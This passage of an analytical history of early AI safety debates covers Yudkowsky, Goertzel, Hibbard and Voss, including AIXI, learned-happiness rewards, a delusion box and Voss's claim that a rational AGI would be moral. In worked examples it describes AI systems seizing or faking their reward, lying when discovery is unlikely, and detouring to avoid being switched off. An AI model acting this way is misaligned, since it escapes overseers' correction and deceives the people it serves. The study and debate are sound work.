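The test proved less than Yudkowsky thought. He told Goertzel that anyone who could not spot the deadly structure in AIXI did not know how to create a safe structure for Novamente. He argued that if Goertzel knew how to build something, he should be able to see at once whether AIXI had it. But engineers often understand their own machines without being able to say how an idealized one would behave. AIXI is also an unusual agent. Yudkowsky (2015) later compared it to the perfect rolling sphere that physicists use to study motion, which rolls differently from real objects.

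Some of AIXI's faults come from the idealization. It treats itself as separate from the world it models, so critics have pointed out that it might destroy its own hardware without understanding that this would end its thinking. Novamente's builders, by contrast, had to deal with limited memory from the start and had already given it a goal of looking after itself. AIXI's behaviour is also not completely settled, because it depends on the language used to measure the length of programs. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) showed that with an unfavourable language, AIXI can score close to the minimum on a standard mathematical measure of intelligence. So Yudkowsky was exaggerating a little when he called it a completely defined system, although this result gives no reason to expect good behaviour from an AIXI with a more ordinary language.

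The danger from reward carries over better because it does not depend on these peculiarities. It requires only a machine that aims at reward and is intelligent enough to take control of that reward from the people who hold it. If Goertzel's plan was to reinforce good behaviour until the machine learned morality, AIXI showed that the plan was incomplete as he had stated it. He still had to name something in Novamente that would make it care about people rather than about the reward they gave it. He might have found an answer in its network of goals, but deeper knowledge of the existing software was not enough, because he himself expected a self-modifying Novamente to change in ways its makers could not follow.

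Years later, in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter proved that a variant of AIXI eventually learns not to seek arbitrary power, if certain assumptions hold. This supports Goertzel's view that a failure in one system need not occur in another. It also supports Yudkowsky's view that a precise model is worth studying, since the proof required one.

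### How far to trust a theory nobody has read

Goertzel agreed that AI morality was a deep problem and that a silent catastrophe "clearly" could happen. But he had found nothing in Yudkowsky's writings that led to even a rough, intuitive estimate of its probability. He also did not think the writings showed that AI morality had no significant chance of going right by accident.

Yudkowsky conceded the second point. His argument rested on a "vast body of unpublished theory" and would have needed at least a book, so he gave only his conclusion, which was that a moral AI had to contain some critical program or string of information far too long to arise by chance. The only ways to get it, he thought, were to transfer it from existing humans or to repeat human evolution with impossible precision. An AI that merely left people alive would need a shorter string but would be about as hard to build.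 He could not prove a figure for the probability of a silent failure, because it depended on what mistakes people tended to make, but he said that every human error in AI morality he had met so far could lead to one.

The argument about chance is sound for coin tosses, which would produce a particular string of 100 bits about once in 10^30 attempts. But Goertzel wanted to teach the machine, which would transfer information from existing humans. In the ideal case, a teacher could convey 100 bits with 100 well-chosen yes-or-no answers. The result would then depend on whether the machine treated the answers as evidence of what is good or only as a guide to earning its reward. The selfish AI in Yudkowsky's example shows how this could go wrong, but the length of the string doesn't show that it must. His claim that every error he had met could lead to silent failure adds little support, because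 he both picked the errors and worked out where they led.

Yudkowsky suggested that Goertzel judge the unpublished theory as one would judge a possible expert, by checking the conclusions that can be checked and using the results to decide how far to trust the rest. As an example of a conclusion to check, he said that humans could easily solve some problems that AIXI could not solve even in principle. Goertzel did not believe it. Legg guessed that the problems might involve mathematical statements like those in Gödel's theorem, which a consistent formal system cannot prove. Yudkowsky answered that AIXItl would probably far outperform people on those.

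Yudkowsky's actual example concerned cooperation between agents that reason alike. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. A player facing an exact copy of himself can reason that the copy will decide as he does, and can therefore choose to cooperate. Yudkowsky argued that AIXItl could not reason this way because it would not recognize the symmetry. He called the idea a "Golden" correlation and said he had explained it to only two people, though he also set out the related decision rule on the list. He later published a full decision theory along similar lines.

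The check showed that at least some of the unpublished theory was real, which gave Goertzel a reason to take Yudkowsky seriously as a critic of AIXI. But it had little bearing on whether a taught AI would turn on its teachers, because an agent can be harmless or dangerous however well it plays against its own copy. The check was better evidence of Yudkowsky's general skill than of the conclusion he wanted Goertzel to accept.

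Yudkowsky described the limits of his own method in the same e-mail. He wrote that he did not understand international politics and did not trust the real experts to have his interests in mind, so unless he became an expert himself, he ended up not knowing who was right. Goertzel could reasonably have said the same about Friendly AI. But if he didn't know, that hardly justified creating a transhuman AI, and it was a fairly good reason to make the modest promise Yudkowsky was asking for.

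## Bill Hibbard: learned happiness, public regulation and a later change of method

In the argument over AIXI, Yudkowsky cited Bill Hibbard as an example of a researcher who answered an objection by pointing to another feature of the design. Hibbard worked at the University of Wisconsin-Madison's Space Science and Engineering Center. In 2001, the year *Creating Friendly AI* appeared, he published his own proposal for the values an AGI should hold.

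Hibbard wanted to replace laws that constrain a machine's behaviour with emotions that guide what it learns. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this recognizer into a more complex machine, to reward it when people were happy and penalize it when they were unhappy. The machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness and would treat those predictions as rewards too. Hibbard described the result as unconditional love for all humans. Yudkowsky later quoted the central passage of this proposal in full.

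He chose this approach partly because he thought Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, such as the rule against injuring a human, contained ambiguities that nobody could resolve. He also believed that brains work by reinforcement learning, and that reasoning evolved to serve that learning by giving minds a model of the world that they could use to solve the credit assignment problem. If so, designing the rewards was the natural way to make an AI safe.

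### What the Institute's guidelines left out

Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, opened with a political objection. *Creating Friendly AI* had predicted that any rules from Congress would be unworkable, and had relied on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to handle the problem. Hibbard replied that history showed the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions. He also doubted that the researchers would get to decide. Somebody might have the breakthrough idea at a $5,000 computer, but the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers owned by corporations that wanted profits and governments that wanted political and military power, and these owners would choose the AIs' values. He expected the dangerous AIs to be those able to form close personal relations with huge numbers of people.

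Hibbard next objected that the guidelines told an AI how to learn its own highest goals but used terms such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without rigorous definitions, so a company could define them to suit itself. *Creating Friendly AI* defined friendliness more fully, but he argued that only a superintelligence could apply the definition, because doing so required knowing most human beings well enough to separate what they all share from individual personality. Until the machine became superintelligent, its programmers would decide which values guided its learning.

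Hibbard also thought the Institute was trying to control the machine's reasoning when it should have been choosing the machine's values. One guideline required an AI to model the causes that had led to its creation and judge whether they were valid. Hibbard wrote two days later that any sufficiently intelligent machine would do this anyway, and that failing to do so would show a lack of intelligence, not a lack of safety. In his view, designers could only make learning and reasoning accurate and efficient. He compared the machine's first values to a baby's love for its mother, which starts from warmth, milk and smiles and grows much richer as the baby learns about her.

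Yudkowsky had answered the critique within a day, agreeing that his theory was incomplete and that this was alarming. He thought a finished version would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the AI's sensory information and computations it knew how to perform. It would also have to specify how to teach a young AI. Until then, he thought, the young AI shouldn't meddle in the world at all.

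He conceded nothing on politics. Few people want to destroy the world on purpose, he wrote, but somebody might do it by accident. He argued that a company that set out to build a profit-maximizing AI would not get rich, because it would not know how to make the AI pursue what its owners intended. People who fought over an AI's values were therefore "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". Anyone who did know how could just as easily give the AI values that represented all of humanity, and would hardly use that knowledge for something so "small and mean".

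The point about accidents is strong, because there is nothing to gain from a machine that nobody can control. The point about character is much weaker, because knowing how to give a machine values does not make a person generous. Yudkowsky supported the second point by saying that anybody able to build a Friendly AI would understand the prisoner's dilemma well enough to find a way to cooperate. But cooperation benefits a player when the others can do something in return, and the owner of the only superintelligence might not need anything from anyone.

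Yudkowsky also listed six assumptions he thought lay behind Hibbard's politics, including that AIs are merely tools, that there will be no hard takeoff, and that a government inspector can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. Hibbard denied saying most of this. He said he had claimed only that unsafe AI was certain without democratic control, not that safe AI would be easy or certain. He added that people already relied on inspectors for nuclear power.

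But Yudkowsky had guessed roughly right about Hibbard's view of the takeoff. Hibbard wrote on 26 May that the first intelligent machines might be decades away, and that years or even decades more would pass before intelligence rose very fast. He saw no real progress on what he called the grounding problem, connecting a word such as "horse" with the sight, sound and smell of horses. Even a very intelligent machine, he thought, would then need long experience to make fine judgements about values. He thought regulation would do more harm than good until machines began to show real intelligence, and expected the public to demand it once they did.

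Goertzel, who had joined the discussion, thought this difference over speed was the key issue. He thought there would be time for government regulation and careful peer review if true AI came gradually, but that the Institute's concerns were more relevant if it came through a sudden insight and rapid self-improvement. He expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring.

### One enforceable regulation

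On the same day, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if a government tried to enforce it. Yudkowsky said that every previous advocate of regulating AI had failed this challenge.

Hibbard admitted that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement, but sent a draft regulation three days later. It would require any machine that learned and could perform at least N mathematical operations a second to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. As in 2001, a learned recognizer would detect happiness, and experts in human behaviour would train the recognizer. He guessed that N should be 10^15, which he hoped was low enough to cover any machine much more intelligent than a person. The rule would not apply to most weather models because they did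 not learn, and other harmless programs could get exemptions after an inspection.

He then described how to enforce it. In the strict version, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could build such machines. Chips with more than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the limit would contain circuits to detect when somebody was combining them into large clusters, and would stop working without an inspection certificate. Police would recruit informers, since an ambitious project needs many people, some of whom may take bribes or feud with each other. Treaties would set up international inspectors like those for nuclear energy. A milder version would also license private projects, with inspectors inside the design teams and the burden of proof on the designers.

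Hibbard listed some ways events could upset the plan. For example, Novamente might reach human-level intelligence with 10^11 operations a second, a ten-thousandth of his limit. His limit is also out of date, because a single leading AI chip now performs about 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so the rule would cover a great many ordinary machines in data centres.

The draft met the demand for detail, so Yudkowsky argued that it failed the other condition, that the rule should make people safer. He replied that a machine could satisfy the rule by giving everyone a euphoria drug or by manufacturing quintillions of tiny mannequins with happy expressions. The rule would appear to work as long as the AI lacked the power to replace people or calculated that it would lose a fight with them. He had described the same silent failure to Goertzel a few months earlier, but now the government would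 be requiring everybody to build a machine that failed this way. He added that if he were given to passing regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's reinforcement architecture.

Hibbard answered that banning reinforcement learning would make machines safe by preventing them from being intelligent. He thought Yudkowsky was imagining a crude machine that pursued immediate rewards. An intelligent one, he argued, would learn that people are happy when they have loving families, enough food, freedom and friends, and unhappy when they are lonely or addicted to drugs. As an example, he said he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

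The comparison supports his argument less than he thought. Hibbard presumably cared about his wife in many ways besides enjoying the sound of her voice, and these gave him reasons to reject the tape recording. His draft gave the machine one initial value, so any reason to reject the mannequins would have to come from that value. Learning what people mean by happiness would make the machine better at predicting people, but would not by itself change what it was trying to get.

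Yudkowsky's objection hardly applied to the enforcement half of the plan. Certificates, licences and inspectors could enforce a different rule just as well, including a ban on building the machine. Twenty years later, Yudkowsky himself called on governments to track AI chips and stop large training runs. In 2003, however, he thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the Institute.

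### Collective Volition

By 2004 both men had new designs. Hibbard now thought a fixed recognizer was unsafe in a changing world, and proposed that the machine never stop learning what happiness looks like. One set of processes would learn to recognize humans and their happiness, and get its reward when the people it currently recognized agreed with it. Another would learn how to act, and get its reward when those people were happy.

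Yudkowsky had proposed Collective Volition, in which a very powerful but non-sentient process would predict what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and use that prediction to decide what to do next. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, called it an improvement because it no longer depended on undefined words such as "good". He also thought it was closer to his own plan than the Institute realized. He argued that any intelligent machine predicts the future in order to satisfy its values, so the prediction step was ordinary intelligence. The rest of the proposal was a way of combining everybody's wishes, much as his own plan combined everybody's happiness.

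His best objection was that if the predictions failed to settle on one answer, the process would not create any superintelligent minds, but another group could still create them by some other method. The Institute would need politics to stop that group, yet its own document recommended ignoring politics. Hibbard also doubted that a small non-profit would be left alone with such a machine. He recalled George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who filed a patent application for an encryption device in 1977 and, by Hibbard's account, was threatened with prison if he continued or publicized the work.

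Hibbard argued less convincingly against the Institute's hope of proving that an AI's main goal would survive its self-modifications. He appealed to Gödel's theorem, which says that a consistent formal system of sufficient power leaves some true statements unproved. The theorem doesn't show that a statement about one program's goal must be one of these, and programmers do prove that particular programs keep particular properties. He also relied on Roger Penrose's argument that people can do mathematics no computer could do, which most logicians reject.

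Hibbard also noticed an inconsistency in the Institute's document. The Institute made fun of proposals like his by describing a system that covers the universe with little smiley faces, but elsewhere it relied on its own system to recognize human screams. He asked why, if one machine could reliably tell when people were suffering, another couldn't tell when they were happy.

### Would the machine make smiling faces?

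The dispute peaked in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter on AI as a global risk. He quoted the 2001 proposal and asked whether a superintelligence built on it would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. He compared the mistake to a well-known story about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. In the story, the network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead, because the weather differed between the training photos with tanks and those without. The published version, Yudkowsky (2012), *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, includes a note that the story may be apocryphal, but that such failures are a major concern for people who build neural networks.

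Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using a network like the Army's. He argued that by the time anybody could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recognizer better than any living person at reading human expressions, and that it would certainly not be fooled by a smiley face, which any human can tell from a person. He asked Yudkowsky to criticize the 2004 design instead.

Yudkowsky thought this missed the point. Hibbard seemed to imagine that the machine would look over its goal, notice an obvious mistake and hand the code back to its makers, but the machine is not separate from its code: "The AI *is* the code." Its goal is whatever the recognizer counts as a smile. Early on, the AI cannot make smiley faces in vast numbers, so its trainers have no occasion to teach it that they don't count. Once it can, the enormous number of smiling pictures will outweigh a few frowning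 humans.

He used two small datasets to explain the difficulty, and Hibbard reproduced them in his reply of 15 June. The AI first learns from fifteen examples. Its trainers mark three human smiles as good and twelve other things, such as dogs, cats and boats, as bad. It later encounters eighteen new things, including two human smiles and three smiley faces. The rule "a smiling human" gets all fifteen training examples right, but so does the rule "anything shaped like a smile". The two rules disagree only about the smiley faces, and the training examples don't contain the information needed to choose between them, which extra computing power can't supply.

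If the AI only sorted photographs, the wrong rule would cause an occasional error. But a superintelligence built to produce as many smiles as possible will look for the thing that satisfies its rule with the fewest resources, and a molecular smiley face takes far fewer than a happy person. So the ambiguous cases that hardly mattered in training could become almost everything the machine makes.

Hibbard accepted that it was better to say the machine must "classify in the same way humans do" than that it must recognize things as accurately as they do. But he thought a machine could learn to do this. People constantly learn to use categories as other people do, he argued, and a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn this too if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. People agree almost unanimously that a smiley face is not a human. He called Yudkowsky's scenario inconsistent because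 it required a machine intelligent enough to rule the world but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person.

The scenario is consistent, because Yudkowsky's machine can tell them apart. A student paid by the page may know which pages are padding and still hand them in. Yudkowsky raised the same difficulty about the 2004 design, whose recognizer looks for signs of human agreement. A machine might produce those signs with tiny speakers that play "Yes! Good job!" The machine also decides whose agreement counts, so an early mistake about who is human would lead it to seek approval from the wrong things.

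However, Yudkowsky had shown only that this failure was possible. A machine could generalize from fifteen examples in many ways. Millions of varied examples would rule out some of these, and people who had thought of smiley faces could include some among the bad examples. Hibbard's second design, unlike his first, also let people keep correcting the machine after it had started work. Language models have since provided much better evidence on how well machines learn human categories and whether this learning affects what they try to do.

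Hibbard told Yudkowsky that he repudiated hard-wired recognition and would intervene if somebody tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper, but he wasn't sure that such a machine would inevitably be unfriendly. Yudkowsky saw no important difference between the old design and the new one, and kept the quotation because nothing in the 2004 paper introduced the idea as clearly. He promised a footnote about Hibbard's objection and later proposal, and the published chapter has one. In a comment printed with the chapter, the philosopher Colin Allen found Yudkowsky's warnings hard to fault but about as practical as telling an investor to "buy low, sell high".

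### An agent that fools itself

In 2011 Hibbard switched from arguing by analogy with babies and brains to defining agents mathematically, in the style of AIXI, and trying to prove what they would do. He started from a result by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, which he set out to overcome in *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011).

Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world. The agent can program the box to replace what it observes with anything it likes. Suppose the agent seeks reward, which can be at most 1 at each step, and would earn an average of r by honest work. With the box it can show itself a reward of 1 every time. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists. Using the box is then worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most

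rP + (1 − P)

The first value is larger once P is above 1/(2 − r). If honest work earns r = 0.7, for example, the agent will choose the box once it is more than about 77% sure that the box exists, and it can become almost certain by exploring. This is self-delusion, in which an agent tampers with its own inputs and ignores the world. Ring and Orseau argued that agents seeking accurate predictions, and agents whose goals depended only on what they observed, would also use the box.

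Hibbard's remedy came from thinking about his dogs. He could neither see nor hear them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and this satisfied him because he cared about their happiness. His satisfaction depended on what he believed about the world rather than on what he currently perceived. He would not want to be deceived about them, because then he could no longer look after them.

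He therefore made the agent calculate utility, its measure of how good things are, in two steps. Let h be the history of everything the agent has done and observed. The agent first looks for the program q that best explains h, giving some preference to shorter programs. This program is its model of the world. It then calculates

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here z is a possible history of the modelled world, P(z | h, q) is the probability of that history given what the agent knows, and u_q(h, z) is how good that history would be. So the agent judges what it thinks has happened in the world, using its observations as evidence.

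One of Hibbard's examples amounts to betting on a coin. The coin keeps the same face for four steps and then lands at random again. At each step the agent bets on the coin's next face, and its utility is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An agent that watches the coin can be sure of three bets in every four and has an even chance on the fourth, so its average is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875

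The agent also has a delusion box that can display either face. If it keeps the box on, it loses track of the real coin and its average score falls to 0.5, so it leaves the box off. An agent whose utility depended on the face it saw would keep the box on, because it could display whichever face it had bet on and score 1 every time.

The remedy depends on the coin being unpredictable. If the coin never changed, an agent that had seen it once would lose nothing by switching the box on. Hibbard pointed this out, but thought the real universe was random enough to keep an agent watching. He also acknowledged that he had shown his result for only two examples and had not proved it for any broad class of agents.

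A more serious limit is that the designer has to define what is good before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard's example was a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent must find things in its model that match "John Smith" and "healthy", and it might find nothing suitable or choose the wrong thing. A wrong match could cause the smiling faces problem again. A machine could have an accurate model of a galaxy full of smiley faces, and so not be deluded, but if its utility function counted them as happy people, it would have no reason to make anything else.

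Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, accepted that agents of Hibbard's type would not tamper with their inputs, but identified the same difficulty, that somebody has to write the utility function by hand. This is hard when the aim is as vague as making humans happy, and harder if the agent stores its picture of the world in a form its designers can't read, as a neural network does.

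Hibbard also proved that an agent would not choose to rewrite its own utility function if it judges each rewrite by its present function and changes only for a definite improvement. Yudkowsky had made the same argument informally, using Gandhi as an example. The proof doesn't address Goertzel's worry about goal drift, because it assumes that the agent never misjudges a rewrite. Hibbard acknowledged that real machines might make errors or fail to stop other agents from corrupting them.

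He later found a conflict between this stability and learning. An agent's first model of the world will be rough, so its designers will want it to update its utility function as the model improves. But Hibbard (2014) warned in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that an agent maximizing its current, rough utility function has a reason to remove the updates. Yudkowsky had worried in 2002 that an AI would protect a wrong goal in this way.

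### Learning values before acting

In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard (2012) tried to avoid writing values down by hand. He compared the problem to translation, where programs that learn from large amounts of real language had outperformed rules written by expert linguists. A machine might likewise learn people's values from what they do and say. But an AI would have to be very powerful to learn those values accurately, and it would be unsafe at that level of power until it had learned them.

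His solution was to divide the job between two agents. The first watches the world and builds a model of it, including each person's values, but does nothing except report the model. Hibbard proved that it has no reason to report a false model, since it doesn't predict what the report will lead to. The second agent takes over the model and acts. To judge a possible future, it presents that future to the modelled people, who explore it in simulation and rate it between 0 and 1. The agent then combines their ratings, giving extra weight to helping the worst off.

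An agent seeking high ratings might change people so that they were easier to please. Hibbard blocked this by using the values people had when the second agent started work. As an invented example, suppose the agent could drug everyone into permanent contentment. The drugged people might rate their lives at 1, but if they would have rated that future at 0.1 when the agent started, the agent counts 0.1. This answers Yudkowsky's 2003 example of a euphoria drug, as long as the model predicts people's ratings correctly. The agent also counts only the people who were alive at the start, so it gains nothing by creating new ones who are more easily satisfied.

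The plan has a large gap near its beginning, because it relies on AIs that are already safe. While the first agent watches, many separate AIs, each about as intelligent as a human, talk with people to draw out their values. Hibbard wanted each AI to deal with one person, so that none would learn how to manipulate a whole society. But anybody who could build so many safe human-level AIs would already have solved much of the problem. Hibbard also offered no proof that the second agent would avoid every unintended behaviour, and he admitted that imagining a future is different from living in it.

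Hibbard had accused the Institute of contempt for ordinary people. Nine years later, it gave the paper a prize for the best AGI safety paper at that year's AGI conference, as Hibbard (2019) recalled in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*. The title page of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* lists the renamed Institute beside his university, and in the book Hibbard credits Yudkowsky with being at the forefront of warning about machines that follow simple instructions too literally.

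### What Hibbard conceded and what he kept

Hibbard explained how much his position had changed in a public exchange of letters with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, between April and July 2012. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), the two agreed that AGI was likely within the century, that it posed existential and other serious risks, and that a good outcome would take careful effort.

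Hibbard now accepted that learning from rewards supplied by the environment was a flawed basis for an AI, citing work by Ring and Orseau and by Daniel Dewey. He added that he had often used "reinforcement learning" loosely, for any agent that tries to maximize future utility. This explains some of his earlier resistance, because Yudkowsky's attack on reward had sounded to him like an attack on having goals at all. He also admitted that people's preferences are often inconsistent and change with experience and propaganda, and that there is no perfect way to combine the preferences of different people. He had no proof that the technical problem could be solved.

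Hibbard still believed that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser agreed that it could learn them, but answered that "capability does not imply motivation". This repeated the 2006 dispute, but Hibbard now had a better reply. He argued that nearly everyone regards human extinction as about the worst thing that could happen, so a utility function built from people's values should rule it out even if the builders got many details wrong.

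Muehlhauser objected that some people think there are fates worse than death, and that a few philosophers think it would be better if nobody existed. He also pointed out that an AI would need to know what counts as a human, which is unclear for people with heavily altered brains or for minds copied into computers. Hibbard softened his claim slightly, from the worst possible value to nearly the worst, and dropped the suggestion that a "broad" range of methods would do. He maintained that philosophers who recommend extinction do not represent human values.

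His argument is reasonable if the machine has learned those values accurately and is trying to satisfy them. But that condition was in dispute, so the argument is little help in judging how likely extinction is when the builders fail to meet it. Muehlhauser also pointed out that avoiding extinction is not enough, since people could survive in zoos or lie on the ground attached to drips. Hibbard agreed that badly specified utility functions would bring serious risks, and attributed his disagreement with Muehlhauser about the size of the technical problem to their different intuitions.

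His political views did not change. He worried more about an AI that learned its owners' values perfectly and dominated everybody else for their benefit than about one that failed to learn human values. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* he imagined a company called Omniscience that supplies everyone with an electronic companion to talk to. Its central AI comes to understand society far better than any person could, and the chief executive, unable to follow its explanations, tells it to maximize profits. The AI might then encourage people to become addicted to it, or start a public movement against regulating AI, without anybody realizing it was responsible.

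Muehlhauser said he was unsure whether the technical or the political problem was harder. He was very worried about an AI that served a narrow group, and just as worried about well-meaning builders who took unintended consequences too lightly. He suggested that governments treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, though he feared this might start an arms race. Hibbard thought AI could not be slowed down because businesses, armies and medical researchers wanted it too much. He preferred to put the effort into safety research and a public movement to make AI benefit everyone.

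## Peter Voss and Adaptive A.I.: trust in a rational machine

Hibbard wanted the law to decide what powerful machines would value. Peter Voss thought AGI would come too fast for lawmakers to keep up, and relied instead on the machine's own ability to reason.

Voss was a businessman. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Peter Voss*, he was born in Germany, moved to South Africa at 12, and worked as an electrician and electronics engineer; in 1987 he took his business-software company public with a staff of 400. After selling it, he spent about ten years studying intelligence, ethics, psychology and the theory of knowledge, and in 2001 he started Adaptive A.I.

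Voss knew what the Singularity Institute was warning about, because the Lifeboat Foundation lists an essay of his on the institute's guidelines for Friendly AI. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a message to the SL4 and AGI lists, Schoon (2003) agreed with Yudkowsky that nobody should try to build a mind without a way to make it competent at judging values. Schoon said Goertzel and Voss disagreed, but thought the dispute might be about when to work on Friendliness rather than whether to.

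### The design and the business

Voss (2002) wrote in *Essentials of general intelligence* that general intelligence is the ability to learn anything. The chapter was for Goertzel and Pennachin's book, then still called *Real AI*. He argued that most AI researchers wasted their effort by loading machines with facts and programming in skills one at a time. He thought a few basic abilities, working together, would let a machine learn the rest for itself.

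Voss's prototype kept everything it learned in one network, which reorganized itself as new patterns arrived. It took in data and acted through plug-in "probes", one of which let it monitor and adjust its own internal settings. It ran on a single ordinary PC with 512 megabytes of memory. Voss aimed first for animal-level intelligence and left language and logic for later because he thought they needed only modest additions. Eventually the machine was meant to understand its own design well enough to improve it, making it what the circle called a "seed AI".

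Voss planned to test the system on simulated tasks in a two-dimensional world. As a security monitor, it would learn what a building normally looks like and report disturbances. As a sight assistant, it would learn to name at least a hundred objects. As a maze explorer, it would learn to avoid bad objects and find hidden good ones. He admitted that other programs had done such things, but he wanted one system to do them all without task-specific programming.

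These tests measured only ability. The chapter has no section on safety, and fear of AGI comes up once, in a list of reasons so few people were working on AGI.

In 2008 Voss launched Smart Action, which used the company's technology to automate business phone calls. He said in Emerj's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?* that hard-coding human knowledge always gives good results faster and more cheaply, so customers push a company towards narrow AI. He ran Smart Action until 2013, then set up a separate company, AGI Innovations, to continue the research.

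### The argument of 2006

Voss made his case for the safety of AGI in a lecture on 10 December 2005, at a Florida colloquium on the legal rights of artificial persons. The published version is Voss (2006), in *Implications of Adaptive Artificial General Intelligence, for Legal Rights and Obligations*. He warned at the start that he would make controversial statements he had no room to support. His argument has four main premises:

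- An AGI will have no agenda of its own unless somebody designs one into it. Desires for life, liberty and power come from evolution, and a designed machine would lack them.
- An AGI will be highly rational, and rationality brings honesty, integrity and other virtues with it.
- An AGI with a mind of its own may therefore be moral, while one that is purely a tool is only as moral as the person using it.
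- The builder's purpose affects the machine's psychology, so it matters whether Adaptive A.I. or the military builds the first one.

He also thought nobody could stop AGI, because too many people already had the essential knowledge and no fundamental technology remained to be invented. Voss expected AGI in less than ten years, and his company projected three to six. After that, he expected a "firm take-off" over months, slower than the one-day take-off some people imagined but still too fast for the law or society to adapt.

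Voss's argument is strongest on the faults of people. He referred readers to two earlier essays, one on rational ethics and the other on why machines will become hyper-intelligent before humans do. People mostly want long and happy lives, he argued, but they lose their tempers and start wars that leave them worse off. A machine that worked out the consequences and had no temper could warn them before they did something stupid. It could also reduce poverty, and people tend to become kinder as their basic needs are met. A world without AGI was dangerous too, because biotechnology and nanotechnology were giving small groups the means to do enormous damage. He also thought people could not make themselves wiser first, because upgrading a brain would be much harder than building a separate machine.

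This is a serious case for wanting a rational and benevolent adviser. It doesn't establish that an AGI would be one.

### Does rationality supply moral aims?

In his 2002 chapter, Voss defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. By that definition, a machine can become more intelligent without its goals getting any better. Yudkowsky made this objection in a later exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, writing that AIs are "not automatically nice", and Caplan (2016) agreed on that point.

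Honesty is a good test, since Voss called it a by-product of rationality. Suppose a lie brings a gain of 1 if nobody discovers it and a loss of 20 if somebody does. With a probability p of discovery, lying pays when

(1 − p) × 1 > p × 20

or when p is below 1/21, about 5%. Most people who deal with the same colleagues for years face worse odds than that, so honesty is good policy for them. But a machine much cleverer than the people checking on it might get p well below 5%, and would then do better by lying, like the selfish AI in Yudkowsky's 2003 example.

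Voss could have answered that morality is more than policy. In the title of his essay on ethics, *True Morality: Rational Principles for Optimal Living*, "optimal living" meant maximizing the length and quality of life. He was broadly sympathetic to Objectivism, the philosophy of the novelist Ayn Rand, who based ethics on what a rational being needs in order to live. An ethics of this kind gives a person who wants a good life some reason to be honest, but Voss thought an AGI was very unlikely to want life at all. In her essay "The Objectivist Ethics", Rand imagined a robot that nothing could damage or destroy, and concluded that it could have no values.

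The mathematical linguist András Kornai also argued from reason to morality. He proposed morality as a restraint on AGI and hoped to prove that it would hold whatever the machine's goals were, just as no machine can square the circle with ruler and compass. He relied on the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must regard their own freedom and well-being as necessary, must therefore claim a right to them, and must grant the same right to everyone else who acts for purposes. The step from needing something to having a right to it is doubtful, since a burglar may need an unlocked window but has no right to one.

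Gewirth's argument also begins with an agent that values its own freedom and well-being, as Rand's begins with one that needs to stay alive. Voss reassured his audience that an AGI would have no such concern for itself. He may have been right about that, or about reason leading to morality, but if an AGI has no concern for itself, neither Gewirth's argument nor Rand's shows that reason would make it moral.

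### Can harmful subgoals arise without evolved drives?

A machine can have a reason to protect itself even if, as Voss reasonably argued, it has no evolved instinct for survival. Yudkowsky had agreed in 2001 that an AI would not resent people or rebel out of pride.

For example, suppose a version of the maze explorer expects to find ten more good objects. The shortest corridor contains a switch with a one-in-five chance of turning the explorer off before it finds any of them, and a detour would lose it one object. The corridor is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 objects on average and the detour is worth 9, so an explorer that understood the switch would take the detour. Its goal of finding objects would be enough to make it do this, without a built-in fear of death.

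The explorer would take the corridor if the chance of being turned off were less than one in ten. A machine with one short job and nothing to gain afterwards would have little reason to protect itself, so it does help if an AGI has no plans for its life. But Voss's design allowed the machine to generate its own goals, and he expected it to go on learning and improving itself. At the Institute's 2007 Singularity Summit, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-improving AIs would try to preserve themselves and acquire resources (Bailey, 2007, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*). Voss spoke at the same meeting about how AI could end poverty and help people make good moral choices.

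Voss did consider that AGIs might want life and power after all. In that case, he said, they would be "quite capable of looking after themselves". This is a reasonable answer to the question he was discussing, whether the law should protect machines from people. But AGIs that want power and can look after themselves are also the danger that worries people who fear harm from machines.

### Is a mind of its own safer than a tool?

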